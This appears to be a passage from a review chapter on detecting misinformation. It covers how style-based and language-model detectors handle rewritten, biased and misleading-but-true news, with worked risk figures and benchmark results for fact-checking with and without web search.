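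Wan and colleagues tried to counter the shortcuts they had planted by paraphrasing, summarising or neutralising the text. When the planted cue was vocabulary, paraphrasing raised BERT's accuracy from 7 to 63 per cent. When it was sentiment, summarising raised accuracy from 9 to only 40 per cent, still worse than guessing on balanced data. Where the planted cue had done little harm, all three methods lowered accuracy by a few points.

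Rewriting first also means running a language model on every article, while much of the appeal of using style is that it needs little computing power. A sober tone also doesn't reliably keep true stories from being flagged. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) tested current language models as judges and reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 5 of 50 true entertainment articles both before and after a rewrite in hard-news style.

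### Whether the facts stayed the same

All the results from the second arm depend on the rewriting leaving the facts unchanged. *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News* (2026) states this assumption and gives each rewritten article the original's label, although tone and facts may change together in real life.

Tahmasebi and colleagues had an expert compare 30 rewritten PolitiFact articles with their originals, ten for each tone. All ten neutral versions kept their facts, but three of the negative ones did not, mostly because the rewriting had altered quotations. The headline result, RoBERTa's fall from 81 to 60, came from a test that made the real articles negative. Some articles still labelled real may therefore have contained invented quotations, and a detector would have been right to flag them.

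The result for neutral wording is better supported, but it rests on only ten articles. If one in four neutral rewrites changed a fact, a sample of ten would still contain no failures about 6 per cent of the time. *MANTIS* checked 60 rewrites, and two annotators agreed after discussion that 58 had kept their claims. In a human check by Wan and colleagues, about 91 per cent did.

The PolitiFact test set is also small, with 45 real and 45 fake articles, so an accuracy of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points. The large falls are well outside that margin, and the 1,584 test articles from GossipCop show the same tendencies. But most of the differences between repaired detectors on PolitiFact are within the margin.

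SheepDog reached an F1 of 93 on unedited LUN articles, which are labeled by type of source. Restyling an article changes its tone but keeps its subject and the names in it, and a detector can use those to guess the source. Passing the restyling test therefore shows only that the detector doesn't depend on the styles tested. The main tests of SheepDog, AdSent and MANTIS all change how articles are presented, so they don't show whether any of the three would detect a changed fact.

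### Vague references in machine-written misinformation

Schuster and colleagues concluded that language models, unlike people, write true and false text in the same style. If so, style will be of little help to detectors as more misinformation is written by machines. Their own figure of 71 per cent suggests that their conclusion is slightly too strong.

Newer evidence seems to contradict them more directly. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked two models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, for neutral texts and misinformation on five topics, such as health and elections. They counted vague references such as "some experts", "local officials" and "in recent months". The requested misinformation contained 0.90 to 1.68 of these per paragraph, depending on the topic, while the neutral texts contained none. The misinformation also used shorter words in nearly every comparison.

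The two findings can both be right, because the experiments varied different things. Schuster and colleagues gave Grover the same kind of request, then sorted the answers by whether they were true. Kanaan and colleagues changed the request, so the style may have depended on the request rather than on whether the result was true. In a separate, larger collection from the same project, annotators examined 150 texts that models wrote when asked for misinformation. They judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false.

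If that also holds for the texts with vague references, the phrases appear because the model was asked to mislead. They would then be a sign of deception more than of falsity, and could still help find campaigns that mass-produce such text. But the evidence comes from two fairly small models, with about 20 to 30 texts of each kind per topic and model, and from a list of phrases that the researchers fixed themselves. Human journalists also write "some experts" and "local officials", often accurately, so the count for honest text would not be zero in real news.

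## Testing on misleading text that states nothing false

The Eastmere council's notice reported twelve clean water samples and left out the other three. Editing an article's facts or tone can't show how a detector handles this notice, because it has no false statement to correct and no excited tone to remove. Testing for this requires texts in which every statement is true but readers still come away with a false belief. Most datasets have no class for such texts, so much of the evidence comes from studies of related problems, such as bias in news reports and headlines that leave out part of the story.

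### How true statements mislead

Writers can mislead with true statements in several ways, and often combine them:

- *Selecting facts.* A profile of a councillor lists the three votes she missed last year but not the 97 she attended.
- *Omitting context.* The most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 US election, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), was about military ballots found in the trash, mostly votes for Donald Trump. The story was true, but its headline left out that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.
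- *Implying a cause.* "Three swimmers fell ill after Eastmere changed its water supplier" may give the right order of events even if the two have nothing to do with each other.
- *Choosing a flattering comparison.* A railway company announces that delays have fallen by a third since last January, a month when heavy snow closed the line.
- *Writing a headline that outruns the story.* In early 2021 a Chicago Tribune headline announced that "a healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media probably never click through to the article, as MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) points out.

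In each case the reader draws the false conclusion. This resembles the implicit deception that Gröndahl and Asokan describe, except that the writer need not intend to mislead. A reporter who has forgotten the snow could repeat the railway's announcement in good faith.

What the reader lacks is often a number. Suppose that 10 million people of the doctor's age get a vaccine that has no effect on their health, and that one in 1,000 people of that age dies in a normal year. In the two weeks after vaccination, the number who die anyway is about

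$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{14}{365} \approx 384$$

Even if a vaccine were harmless, newspapers could print hundreds of accurate headlines about it like the Tribune's. Those headlines would have the same style as one about a death that a vaccine really caused.

### One risk, two reports

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 adults gets a blood clot in a year, and that the figure rises to 2 in 10,000 for those who take a certain tablet. A reporter can describe the increase as a ratio or as a difference:

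$$\frac{2/10{,}000}{1/10{,}000} = 2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{2}{10{,}000} - \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

The first version uses the ratio:

> The agency followed adults who took the tablet for a year. The tablet doubled their risk of a blood clot.

The second uses the difference:

> The agency followed adults who took the tablet for a year. The tablet added one blood clot per 10,000 adults.

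Each version has 20 words. The scores in the table use the same word lists and weights as those for the two Eastmere passages, with all the verbs counted as descriptive.

| Measure | "Doubled" | "One per 10,000" |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion words per 100 words | 0 | 0 |
| Boosters per 100 words | 0 | 0 |
| Hedges per 100 words | 0 | 0 |
| Abstractness, without nouns | 3 ÷ 3 = 1.00 | 3 ÷ 3 = 1.00 |
| Abstractness, with nouns | 43 ÷ 11 = 3.91 | 43 ÷ 11 = 3.91 |
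| Concreteness of common nouns | 31 ÷ 8 = 3.88 | 34 ÷ 8 = 4.25 |
| Named places, times and quantities per 100 words | 1 ÷ 20 × 100 = 5 | 3 ÷ 20 × 100 = 15 |

The two versions score the same for emotion, certainty and abstractness. The second is slightly more concrete and contains more figures, so a detector that uses detail as a sign of reliability would rate it as more reliable.

But which version misleads depends on the reader. "Doubled" may alarm a patient deciding whether to take the tablet, although 9,998 of every 10,000 users have no clot. "One per 10,000" may sound negligible to a health minister deciding whether to offer it to 50 million people, although it means 5,000 extra clots a year. Since the same sentence can mislead one reader and inform another, no measurement of the sentence alone can determine whether it is misleading.

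"Doubled" also leaves out the absolute size of the increase, so it would be just as accurate for a rise from 10 to 20 per cent. "One per 10,000" leaves out how large the increase is relative to the original risk, so it would be just as accurate for a rise from 1 to 101 in a million. A reporter could convey both by writing "from 1 to 2 in 10,000".

Leitner and colleagues cite a real message of the first kind, that a contraceptive pill raises the relative risk of thrombosis by 100 per cent. They give it as an example of accurate information in a format that people find hard to understand. A program could flag any relative risk that appears without a baseline risk, which would be a sensible check for health news. But that check looks for missing information, and its builder has to know in advance which information matters.

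### Bias in wording and bias in facts

*In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) measured how much of the bias in ordinary news comes from wording and how much from the choice of facts. Its dataset, BASIL, contains articles on 100 events from 2010 to 2019, each covered by Fox News, The New York Times and the Huffington Post. Annotators read the three articles on an event together, without knowing which outlet had published each one. They marked every passage that tended to change a reader's feelings about one of the main people or groups in the story.

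The annotators distinguished two kinds of bias. *Lexical bias* comes from the choice of words, and an editor can remove it without changing the meaning. Fox News, for instance, wrote that Democratic presidential candidates "wasted no time" in demanding the release of the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. *Informational bias* comes from including tangential, speculative or background information. The same article added that several candidates were using petitions about the report to gather supporters and their email addresses. Fan and colleagues note that this detail would be harmless in an article about campaigning, but here it suggests that the candidates are exploiting the situation.

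Of the 1,727 passages the annotators marked, 72 per cent showed informational bias and 28 per cent lexical bias. The informational share ranged from 69 to 74 per cent across the three outlets. Rewriting these articles in a neutral tone, as AdSent does before classifying articles, would therefore leave most of the marked passages biased. Almost half of the informational bias was in quotations, so a program that skips quotations to measure only the reporter's wording would miss that portion.

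Bias in the choice of facts can overlap with bias in the choice of words. *Disentangling Structure and Style* (2023) illustrates informational bias with a BASIL sentence about a group that spent much of a day "scurrying to make travel arrangements" after an unexpected call from Trump. The writer chose to include the travel arrangements and also chose the word "scurrying" to describe them.

Fan and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT to find each kind of bias, one sentence at a time. The table gives F1 scores in per cent. The row for flagging every sentence is calculated from the share of sentences in the dataset that contain each kind of bias, about 15 per cent for informational bias and 6 per cent for lexical bias.

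| Task | Informational bias | Lexical bias |
|---|---|---|
| Find biased sentences | 43 | 31 |
| Flag every sentence | 27 | 11 |
| Mark the biased words in a sentence known to be biased | 19 | 26 |
| Find the sentences, then mark the words | 7 | 13 |

On the first task, BERT scored higher on informational bias than on lexical bias. Fan and colleagues suggest that the sentence as a whole contains more clues to informational bias. But informational bias is also more common, which raises any method's score and gave BERT nearly three times as many examples to learn from. BERT beat a baseline that flags every sentence by 17 points on informational bias and 21 on lexical bias. The scores varied considerably between test sets, so the difference between these two gains may be due to chance.

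When BERT had to identify the biased words themselves, it did better on lexical bias, though it did poorly on both kinds. Simple word lists did far worse than BERT, even on lexical bias. The better of two lists, which contained subjective words, found less than 1 per cent of it. BERT dates from 2018, and newer models that can read all three articles at once might do much better.

People also found it hard to decide what counts as bias. Before two annotators discussed their answers, their agreement had an F1 of only 0.34 for informational bias and 0.14 for lexical bias. They sometimes marked a policy as negative just because they disliked it. When they couldn't decide whether a detail was relevant background or bias, they checked the other two articles. If another outlet had included the same detail, it was probably relevant. A detector that scores one article at a time can't make this comparison,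 even if it measures style well.

BASIL only approximates a test on misleading text. Annotators could mark only passages that were present, so the dataset doesn't directly record what an article left out. A biased detail may also be informative. Learning about the petitions could give readers a more accurate view of the candidates, even if the reporter mentioned the petitions to make the candidates look bad.

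### Headlines that leave out the story

Omissions are easier to study when the missing information is known. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared news previews, each a headline and an image, with the full articles. People often see only the preview, and the paper cites a finding that users share more than 75 per cent of links without opening them.

Their dataset has 6,000 previews, half of them labelled misleading. To assign the labels, GPT-4.1 described what a reader would understand from the preview alone and then from the full article. It labelled the preview misleading if the article overturned the first impression instead of just adding detail. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the process independently. The two models agreed on about 84 per cent of the previews, and the researchers discarded the rest.

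One headline reads "Members of the Turkish military stand guard" in Istanbul's Taksim Square. It suggests that soldiers are keeping order, but the article is about a failed military coup that killed more than 265 people. The headline is calm and specific, so the usual style features would not lead a detector to flag it. In a human check, one annotator did not find the preview misleading because they had already connected the picture with the coup. The effect depends partly on what the reader knows, as it does with the two reports on the tablet.

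A language model sorted the 500 misleading previews in the test set into categories drawn up by two experts. It classified 323 as missing background or conditions, and the rest as having other problems, such as a misleading cause or an unrepresentative example.

Li and colleagues tested several open models that can process both text and images. Each model received the full article as well as the preview.

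| Model | Misleading previews caught | Other previews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 71% | 32% |
| Llama3-VL-90B | 58% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned on the dataset | 88% | 16% |

Even with the missing information available, the smaller models without special training missed more than half of the misleading previews. The reasoning version caught more but also treated many harmless differences as misleading. Stronger models now exist, so the percentages are better evidence of the task's difficulty than of what current models can do. The task would be harder for a style-based detector than for any model in the table, because the detector would have only the preview.

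Li and colleagues also had GPT-5 correct the misleading headlines by adding at most three words and keeping the style, tone and sentence structure as close to the original as possible. The corrections removed the misleading impression in 54 per cent of the 500 test cases. When GPT-5 could ignore the original style but still had to keep to the length limit, it succeeded in 78 per cent. The remaining cases were hard to correct mainly because the image itself gave the wrong impression.

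The light corrections allow a nearly controlled test of detectors that rely on style. Each pair of headlines describes the same article in much the same way, but only one misleads, so such a detector should give both nearly the same score. The researchers didn't run this test, but it could be done with their 265 headlines that GPT-5 corrected under both sets of rules.

Three annotators agreed with the misleading labels about 94 per cent of the time, but they saw the model's reasoning and verdict before giving their own, which could have influenced them. The standard for "misleading" is broad. One headline, which says that Bernie Sanders is campaigning in Columbia, South Carolina, on Monday, counts as misleading because the article is about anger at Wall Street in both parties. Many readers would probably call that an uninformative photo caption. The researchers also dropped the previews on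 which the two models disagreed, so the dataset contains fewer borderline cases than a detector would encounter in use.

### The reach of unflagged stories

Misleading but accurate stories would matter less if few people saw them or if they had little influence. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024), writing in the journal Science, estimated both for Facebook posts about Covid-19 vaccines. They compared links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation with unflagged links that still encouraged doubts about the vaccine. MIT Sloan describes their method, which had four steps:

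1. In randomised experiments, they showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine-related stories and measured how each headline changed people's intention to get vaccinated.
2. They had other people rate the headlines for qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. The rating that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harms people's health.
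3. They used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine-related links that were widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of 2021.
4. They combined each predicted effect with the number of people who had seen the link.

In simplified form, the estimate for a group of links is

$$\text{change per user} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i v_i\,e_i$$

where *N* is the number of US Facebook users, about 233 million, *v* is a link's number of views, and *e* is its predicted effect on a person who sees it.

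The flagged links had 8.7 million views, or 0.3 per cent of the 2.7 billion views of all vaccine-related links. These figures come from CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report by an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. It also reports that false claims about the vaccine lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points. Using that effect for every view of a flagged link gives a rough check on the published estimate:

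$$\frac{8.7 \text{ million}}{233 \text{ million}} \times 1.5 \approx 0.06 \text{ percentage points}$$

The researchers estimated an effect of 0.05 points for the flagged links and 2.28 points for the unflagged sceptical ones, about 46 times as large. The flagged links were more persuasive per view, but far fewer people saw them.

The Tribune's headline about the doctor had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. At about 0.24 views per user, each view would have needed to lower intentions by only 0.21 points to match the total effect of the flagged links. The headline contains none of the boosters, hedges or eight emotion words used to score the Eastmere passages. It also gives an exact interval, "two weeks", which many detectors would treat as a sign of care.

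Publisher-level labels would not have helped much either. Websites rated low in credibility received 5.1 per cent of the views. A detector that recognised all of them would still have passed the Tribune story and the other mainstream reports.

However, the factor of 46 is not a direct comparison between true but misleading text and false text. The unflagged group consists of links predicted to make people less willing to get vaccinated. Some may have contained false claims that fact-checkers never examined. Others may have been fair reports of real side effects, which can make readers hesitate without misleading them. Flagging may also have reduced views of the flagged links, in which case their low impact is partly due to fact-checking.

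The estimates also depend on assumptions. The experiments measured people's intentions after they read a headline in a survey, and the researchers predicted most links' effects instead of measuring them. Adding up the effects assumes that a tenth discouraging headline matters about as much as the first. The estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without the sceptical content is rougher still, and Allen calls it "back-of-the-envelope". But the gap in views is so large that moderate errors in the predicted effects would not reverse the comparison.

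The second step matters most for detection. Headlines discouraged vaccination by suggesting that the vaccine is harmful. That suggestion is part of a headline's meaning, and a writer can make it in the tone of a tabloid or a medical journal.

### Similar facts, different styles

The findings of Lee, Booth and colleagues (2024) seem much more favourable to style-based detection. In *Misinformation is not about Bad Facts*, a study of Australian news, they argue that far-right and moderate publishers provide similarly complete information but write in different styles. If so, fact-checkers would find little wrong with articles that feed fringe beliefs, but a style-based detector could still use the difference in style.

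The Trust Index measures how completely an article covers an event. A program groups articles about the same event and clusters similar sentences into "details". An article's score is the share of the event's details that it covers. Left-leaning publishers scored slightly higher than right-leaning ones in each of 14 subject categories, with differences between 0.03 and 0.40 standard deviations. In the "top stories" category, for example, left-leaning publishers averaged 0.60 and right-leaning ones 0.54.

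This is weaker support for their conclusion than it looks. The comparison is between left and right, with moderate and extreme publishers on each side combined, so it doesn't show how complete the far-right publishers' articles are.

An article can also be unfair even if it covers most of the details. If ten details about the tablet appear in the coverage and an article leaves out only the original risk of 1 in 10,000, it scores 0.9 but may mislead every patient who reads it. The index doesn't lower an article's score for adding a slanted detail, such as the one about petitions. Because the index measures agreement between news reports, it also treats an error that they all repeat as a detail that a complete article should include.

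The evidence on style conflicts too. Lee and colleagues first compared far-right publishers with all others on 117 LIWC categories in four subject areas. Of these 468 comparisons, 21 showed a statistically significant difference. Only two differences were large, one in words for men in financial news (based on 13 far-right articles) and the other in negative emotion words in climate news (based on 12). The researchers conclude that LIWC alone is not enough to tell the publishers apart.

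They then trained a random forest on a larger set of features, using 14,758 articles from each of three groups: articles by far-right publishers, articles by moderate publishers, and articles shared by far-right Twitter users. The model easily distinguished the far-right publishers' articles from the rest. It may have worked when LIWC alone had not because it combined many small differences.

But the classifier may also have learned the publishers' house styles, because Lee and colleagues do not mention keeping each publisher's articles together when they split the data for testing. Some features, such as the dictionary categories for soldiers and weaponry, also describe an article's subject more than its style.

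The far-right Twitter users in Lee and colleagues' study shared about 16,000 articles from moderate publishers and about 13,000 from far-right ones. Lee and colleagues argue that these users pick whatever supports their views, including accurate reports from sources they oppose. The classifier most often confused the articles these users shared with articles by moderate publishers, which is unsurprising if many came from those publishers.

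Choosing which accurate articles to share can mislead people in the same way as choosing which facts to include in one article. Someone who shares every accurate report of a crime by an immigrant, and nothing else about immigrants, can give followers a badly distorted picture. A detector that scores each article separately would classify them all as ordinary news. To detect the distortion, it would need the whole collection and information about what the user had left out. Such sharing isn't always misleading, though, since people also share articles to criticise them.

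Lee and colleagues' study therefore supports using style to identify certain publishers and communities. It doesn't test whether style can identify misleading articles, because nobody labelled the news articles as misleading or not.

### Whether misleading text has recognisable marks

Sander van der Linden, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, and Daniel Williams, a philosopher, hold opposing positions relevant to what any detector could achieve, but they agree that true statements can mislead. Van der Linden and his colleague Jon Roozenbeek use a definition of misinformation that includes statements without relevant context and arguments that rely on a fallacy. The research institute FuJo adopts the same definition in an overview.

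Van der Linden holds that misinformation tends to use a limited set of techniques that people can learn to recognise. *Book Review*, published by the vaccine alliance Gavi, lists six that his group calls hallmarks of misinformation: discrediting critics, playing on emotions, provoking polarisation, posing as experts or news outlets, promoting conspiracy theories, and trolling. His online game *Bad News* lets players practise such techniques so that they notice them elsewhere.

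Williams (2022), in *The focus on misinformation leads to a profound misunderstanding*, argues that concentrating on misinformation distracts from more important ways that information misleads. In his account, people compete for audiences and are rewarded for giving social groups good justifications for what those groups already want to believe. A writer can build such a justification from accurate facts, and there is little reason to expect these justifications to share a style, since an audience that values sober analysis will reward a sober one.

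Van der Linden's best evidence comes from tests on people. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 806 Instagram users. Those who had received training were 21 percentage points better at identifying manipulation in a news headline than those who had not, and the effect lasted five months. This is strong evidence that people can learn to recognise at least some techniques under realistic conditions.

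It is weaker evidence that the techniques separate misleading text from honest text. Spotting more manipulation is an improvement only if people don't also become more suspicious of honest headlines. The techniques must also be much more common in misleading text than in honest text, or most texts that use them will be honest.

Zhao and Fu's health items show how demanding this second condition is. Sentiment words appeared in 76 per cent of the rumours and 29 per cent of the true items. If 1 per cent of all texts were misinformation, fewer than 3 per cent of the texts with sentiment words would be misinformation. The difference in frequency counts against the strongest version of Williams's position, that misinformation has no typical marks at all. But the mark is useful only where misinformation is already common, which counts against treating a mark as good evidence about an individual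 text.

Some misleading techniques are easier to detect from wording than others. Loaded language, a familiar form of propaganda, is in the words themselves, so a program can at least search for "disaster" or "betrayed". A false dichotomy, another strategy in *Bad News* according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A*, presents two options as if there were no others. "Either the council replaces the pipes or the lead stays in the water" has a recognisable form, but it's a fallacy only if something else, such as a filter, would also remove the lead. A program that recognises "either" and "or" therefore also needs information about filters. Similarly, detecting an argument that names one cause and ignores the rest requires information about the other causes.

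BASIL allows a rough comparison, although it did not label propaganda techniques. Its lexical bias resembles loaded language, while its informational bias depends more on context. BERT scored better at marking the words that carry lexical bias than at marking informational bias, which is consistent with this difference, but the test sets were small.

Van der Linden's six techniques fit the examples of true but misleading text poorly. None of them clearly applies to the headline about Turkish soldiers or to either report on the tablet. The Tribune's headline is less clear-cut because it may play on fear. MIT Sloan and Penn Engineering both describe its style as clickbait, so a detector trained on clickbait might have caught it. In a 2023 survey of 150 misinformation experts, reported by the Pulitzer Center, more than half agreed or tended to agree that clickbait headlines count as misinformation.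 But a clickbait detector would also flag teasing headlines on harmless articles, such as recipes.

Williams has the better argument about texts like these. His position creates a practical problem, though, because without recognisable marks someone has to decide case by case what is misleading, and people will dispute those decisions. According to an essay in Scientific American about the Facebook findings, researchers who study misleading but not clearly false content are much more open to accusations of bias. They are safer if they study only obvious falsehoods, but then they miss most of the problem.

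Training people may still help with omissions, even where scoring text does not. The trained Instagram users were also more likely to click a link to learn more. A reader who becomes suspicious of the headline about Taksim Square can open the article and learn about the coup. The suspicion doesn't have to be very accurate, because checking takes only a few seconds.

Researchers could test the disagreement more directly with the headline pairs that Li and colleagues produced. They could show trained and untrained readers either the original or the lightly corrected headline, without the article, and run a style-based detector on the same headlines. If misleading text has recognisable marks even when it states nothing false, the trained readers and the detector should flag the originals more often than the corrections. If they flag both equally often, the marks they rely on belong to a different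 kind of misinformation.

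## Using language models and outside evidence

A style-based detector can't tell whether a reported lead reading should be 4 micrograms or 40. A large language model might be able to, because it learns many facts from its training text and a developer can connect it to a search engine. Researchers have tested models with and without search, and the results differ a good deal.

### True stories about celebrities

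Experiments have shown that general language models classify many fake stories as real once the stories are rewritten in a neutral tone. Entertainment news can be used to test for the opposite error, classifying true stories as fake, because it is often accurate despite its excitable style. The celebrity website TMZ, for example, reported Michael Jackson's death in 2009 almost an hour before the television networks confirmed it.

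*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, from May 2026, measured how often four models call entertainment news fake. All the articles came from GossipCop and were true. Most were about celebrities, but some were hard news, such as politics and crime. Each model received only an article's text and had to answer "real" or "fake".

| Model | True entertainment news called fake | True hard news called fake | Gap |
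|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 297 of 1,421 (20.9%) | 46 of 379 (12.1%) | 8.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 249 of 1,421 (17.5%) | 28 of 379 (7.4%) | 10.1 points |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash labelled very few true articles of either kind as fake and showed no comparable gap, so the bias is avoidable. A good detector must also catch fakes, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did poorly on both counts. It caught only 51 per cent of a separate set of 347 fake entertainment articles.

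To test whether tone caused the false alarms, the study used DeepSeek-V3.2 to rewrite 50 of the true entertainment articles as hard news. If tone were the main cause, the rewriting should have removed most of the errors. DeepSeek-V3.2 still made five errors, because three disappeared and three new ones appeared. GPT-5.2's errors rose from 11 to 16.

Style alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the problem, at least for GPT-5.2. Five errors are too few to say much about DeepSeek-V3.2, and its answers are also unstable. When it judged its 249 false alarms again with the same prompt, it called 94 of them real, so some of the three corrections could have happened without any rewriting.

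The models also gave a one-sentence reason for each verdict. In 35 of the 85 false alarms, they treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, and in 27 they dismissed entertainment journalism as a weak source. They did both in six cases and neither in 29. A stated reason may not be the real cause of a verdict, but the point about private life is fair. Nobody can tell from an article's text whether a couple argued, and the test did not allow "unknown" as a verdict.

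Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as an entertainment-news fact-checker removed 77 of its 155 false alarms, and the model still caught about as many fakes as before. In a small trial with GPT-5.2, the same instruction removed 3 of 33 false alarms but created 7 new ones. A developer would therefore have to test a fix like this on each model.

### Word associations and remembered outlets

A model may also have learned which outlets have a bad reputation. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose reviewers assess news sites. The models correctly identified 85 to 97 per cent of the unreliable outlets but made more errors on reliable ones. GPT-4o mini called 32 per cent of these unreliable, and Llama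 4 Maverick 35 per cent. All six made this mistake more often with right-leaning outlets.

Each model also listed keywords to justify its rating. Keywords for reliable outlets often referred to neutrality and factual reporting, while those for unreliable outlets included "misinformation", "conspiracy" and "bias". The words that models picked out from unreliable outlets' homepages included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". Loru and colleagues suggest that the models rely on word associations and patterns from their training instead of reasoning about the content. They call the result *epistemia*, an illusion of knowledge created when plausibility replaces verification.

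The keywords are only indirect evidence for this, because a model can cite words that didn't influence its rating. In a more informative test, the researchers gave the models only an outlet's web address. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 of 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. The homepage hardly improved GPT-4o mini's score, so its ratings probably depended more on what it had learned about the outlets than on their wording, although an address can also contain hints of its own. Knowledge about outlets, like publisher-level labels, is of little use for rating a new website or for telling an outlet's false articles from its true ones.

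Loru and colleagues also compared 50 people with agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a series of steps. Both groups chose and ranked criteria for reliability, read an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. The people gave more weight to professional writing and manipulative language, while the agents ranked openness about ownership higher. On the 27 Italian outlets that both groups rated, the people's verdicts did not meaningfully agree with NewsGuard's. The agents identified all the unreliable outlets but also judged many reliable ones unreliable. The sample was small and the people were not experts, but the result gives no reason to think that readers who look for good style can identify reliable outlets.

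### Scoring claims without a search

Short claims have little style to measure and usually no house style, so they test what a model knows more directly. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini, without web search, to score about 2.6 million posts on X from 0 (not misleading) to 1 (extremely misleading). They checked the method on 2,159 claims that PolitiFact had rated, and repeated the check with the full-sized GPT-5.4.

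| PolitiFact verdict | Claims | Mean score, GPT-5.4 mini | Mean score, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 67 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Mostly true | 134 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Mostly false | 200 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| False | 1,758 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The average scores are in the right order, but GPT-5.4 mini gave even true claims high scores. At the chosen threshold of 0.86, it correctly classified 92 per cent of the false or mostly false claims but only 52 per cent of the true or mostly true ones. GPT-5.4, with its own threshold, correctly classified 91 and 66 per cent respectively.

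On these claims, about 95 per cent of what GPT-5.4 mini flagged was false or mostly false. That figure is high mainly because 91 per cent of the claims were. If only one claim in ten were false and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.92}{0.1 \times 0.92 + 0.9 \times 0.48} \approx 18\%$$

The error rates would probably change in ordinary use. PolitiFact tends to check claims that sound doubtful, so everyday true statements may get lower scores. Posts on X that had attracted no correction averaged 0.47. But PolitiFact published these verdicts between 2022 and 2024, so GPT-5.4 mini may have learned some of them in training, an advantage it wouldn't have with new claims. Chuai and colleagues use the scores to compare groups of posts and don't treat a flagged post as verified misinformation.

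### Retrieving evidence

A program that can look things up doesn't have to depend on what a model has learned. Systems of this kind usually work in three steps:

1. *Find the claim.* The program rewrites each checkable statement so that it makes sense by itself. "It was only 4 micrograms" might become "A laboratory measured 4 micrograms of lead per litre in Eastmere's water on 3 March."
2. *Retrieve evidence.* It searches for documents that could settle the claim, such as the laboratory's published results.
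3. *Judge support.* A model decides whether each passage supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.

This addresses the basic weakness of style, because at most one of the readings of 4 and 40 micrograms matches the laboratory's record.

Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) measured how much a search can help in *CommunityFact*. They turned Community Notes from 2025, which are corrections that volunteers write and rate on X, into 15,992 self-contained claims about politics and finance in five languages. The table shows results on the 3,578 most recent claims for the three models that could search. Scores are F1 averaged over true and false claims, in per cent, and a coin flip would score about 49.

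| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 54.8 | 75.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 68.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| Grok-4.3 | 53.9 | 71.6 | 83.8 |

Searching helped all three models, and even GPT-5-nano with search beat the best of the ten models without it. Reasoning without evidence helped GPT-5-nano and Grok-4.3 but slightly lowered the scores of Gemini-2.5-Flash and two other models. An audit found that the benchmark's labels matched independent judgements for only 90 per cent of claims, so some of the remaining errors may be due to wrong labels.

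The results probably overstate how well search would help catch misinformation early. Volunteers had already corrected the posts behind these claims, and by the time of the tests a search could find their sources or other fact-checks. A model checking a rumour in its first hour would have much less evidence to find.

Citing more sources doesn't always improve a model's score. When Singh and colleagues gave Grok-4.3 the links cited in the notes, it cited fewer sources per claim (13.9 instead of 21.9), and its score rose by 2.0 points. GPT-5-nano gained 1.5 points, but Gemini-2.5-Flash, which hardly used the suggested websites, did not improve.

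Search helped less in a later study. *WildSEEK* (August 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on questions from people looking for information, and turning on search did not meaningfully improve the models' factual accuracy. The difference in tasks may explain this, since a model can answer many ordinary questions from its training, whereas the claims in *CommunityFact* often concern recent or local events.

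Models also don't always use a search tool when they have one. In *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study of news outlets, agents could search the web while rating 71 outlets. Gemini-based agents did so for 23 per cent of them and GPT-based agents for 20 per cent. The instructions described search partly as a fallback, which may have discouraged the agents from using it.

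Other models find the right document but don't use what it contains. *Retrieved but Not Read* (October 2026) investigates this problem in several models, including GPT-5.6 Luna with its own web search. Some of its tests use pairs of claims about a fact that has changed, one with the old value and one with the current one. Such pairs would also be a good test for misinformation detectors, because the two claims differ only in that value.

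### What retrieval cannot settle

Retrieval works only if someone has recorded the relevant fact where the program can find it. If Eastmere's laboratory never publishes its readings, a search can't show whether a reading was 4 micrograms or 40. A program must therefore be able to leave a claim undecided. Coverage can also differ between languages and subjects. With search, GPT-5-nano scored 83.6 on Japanese financial claims and 59.5 on French ones, although each group had fewer than 130 claims.

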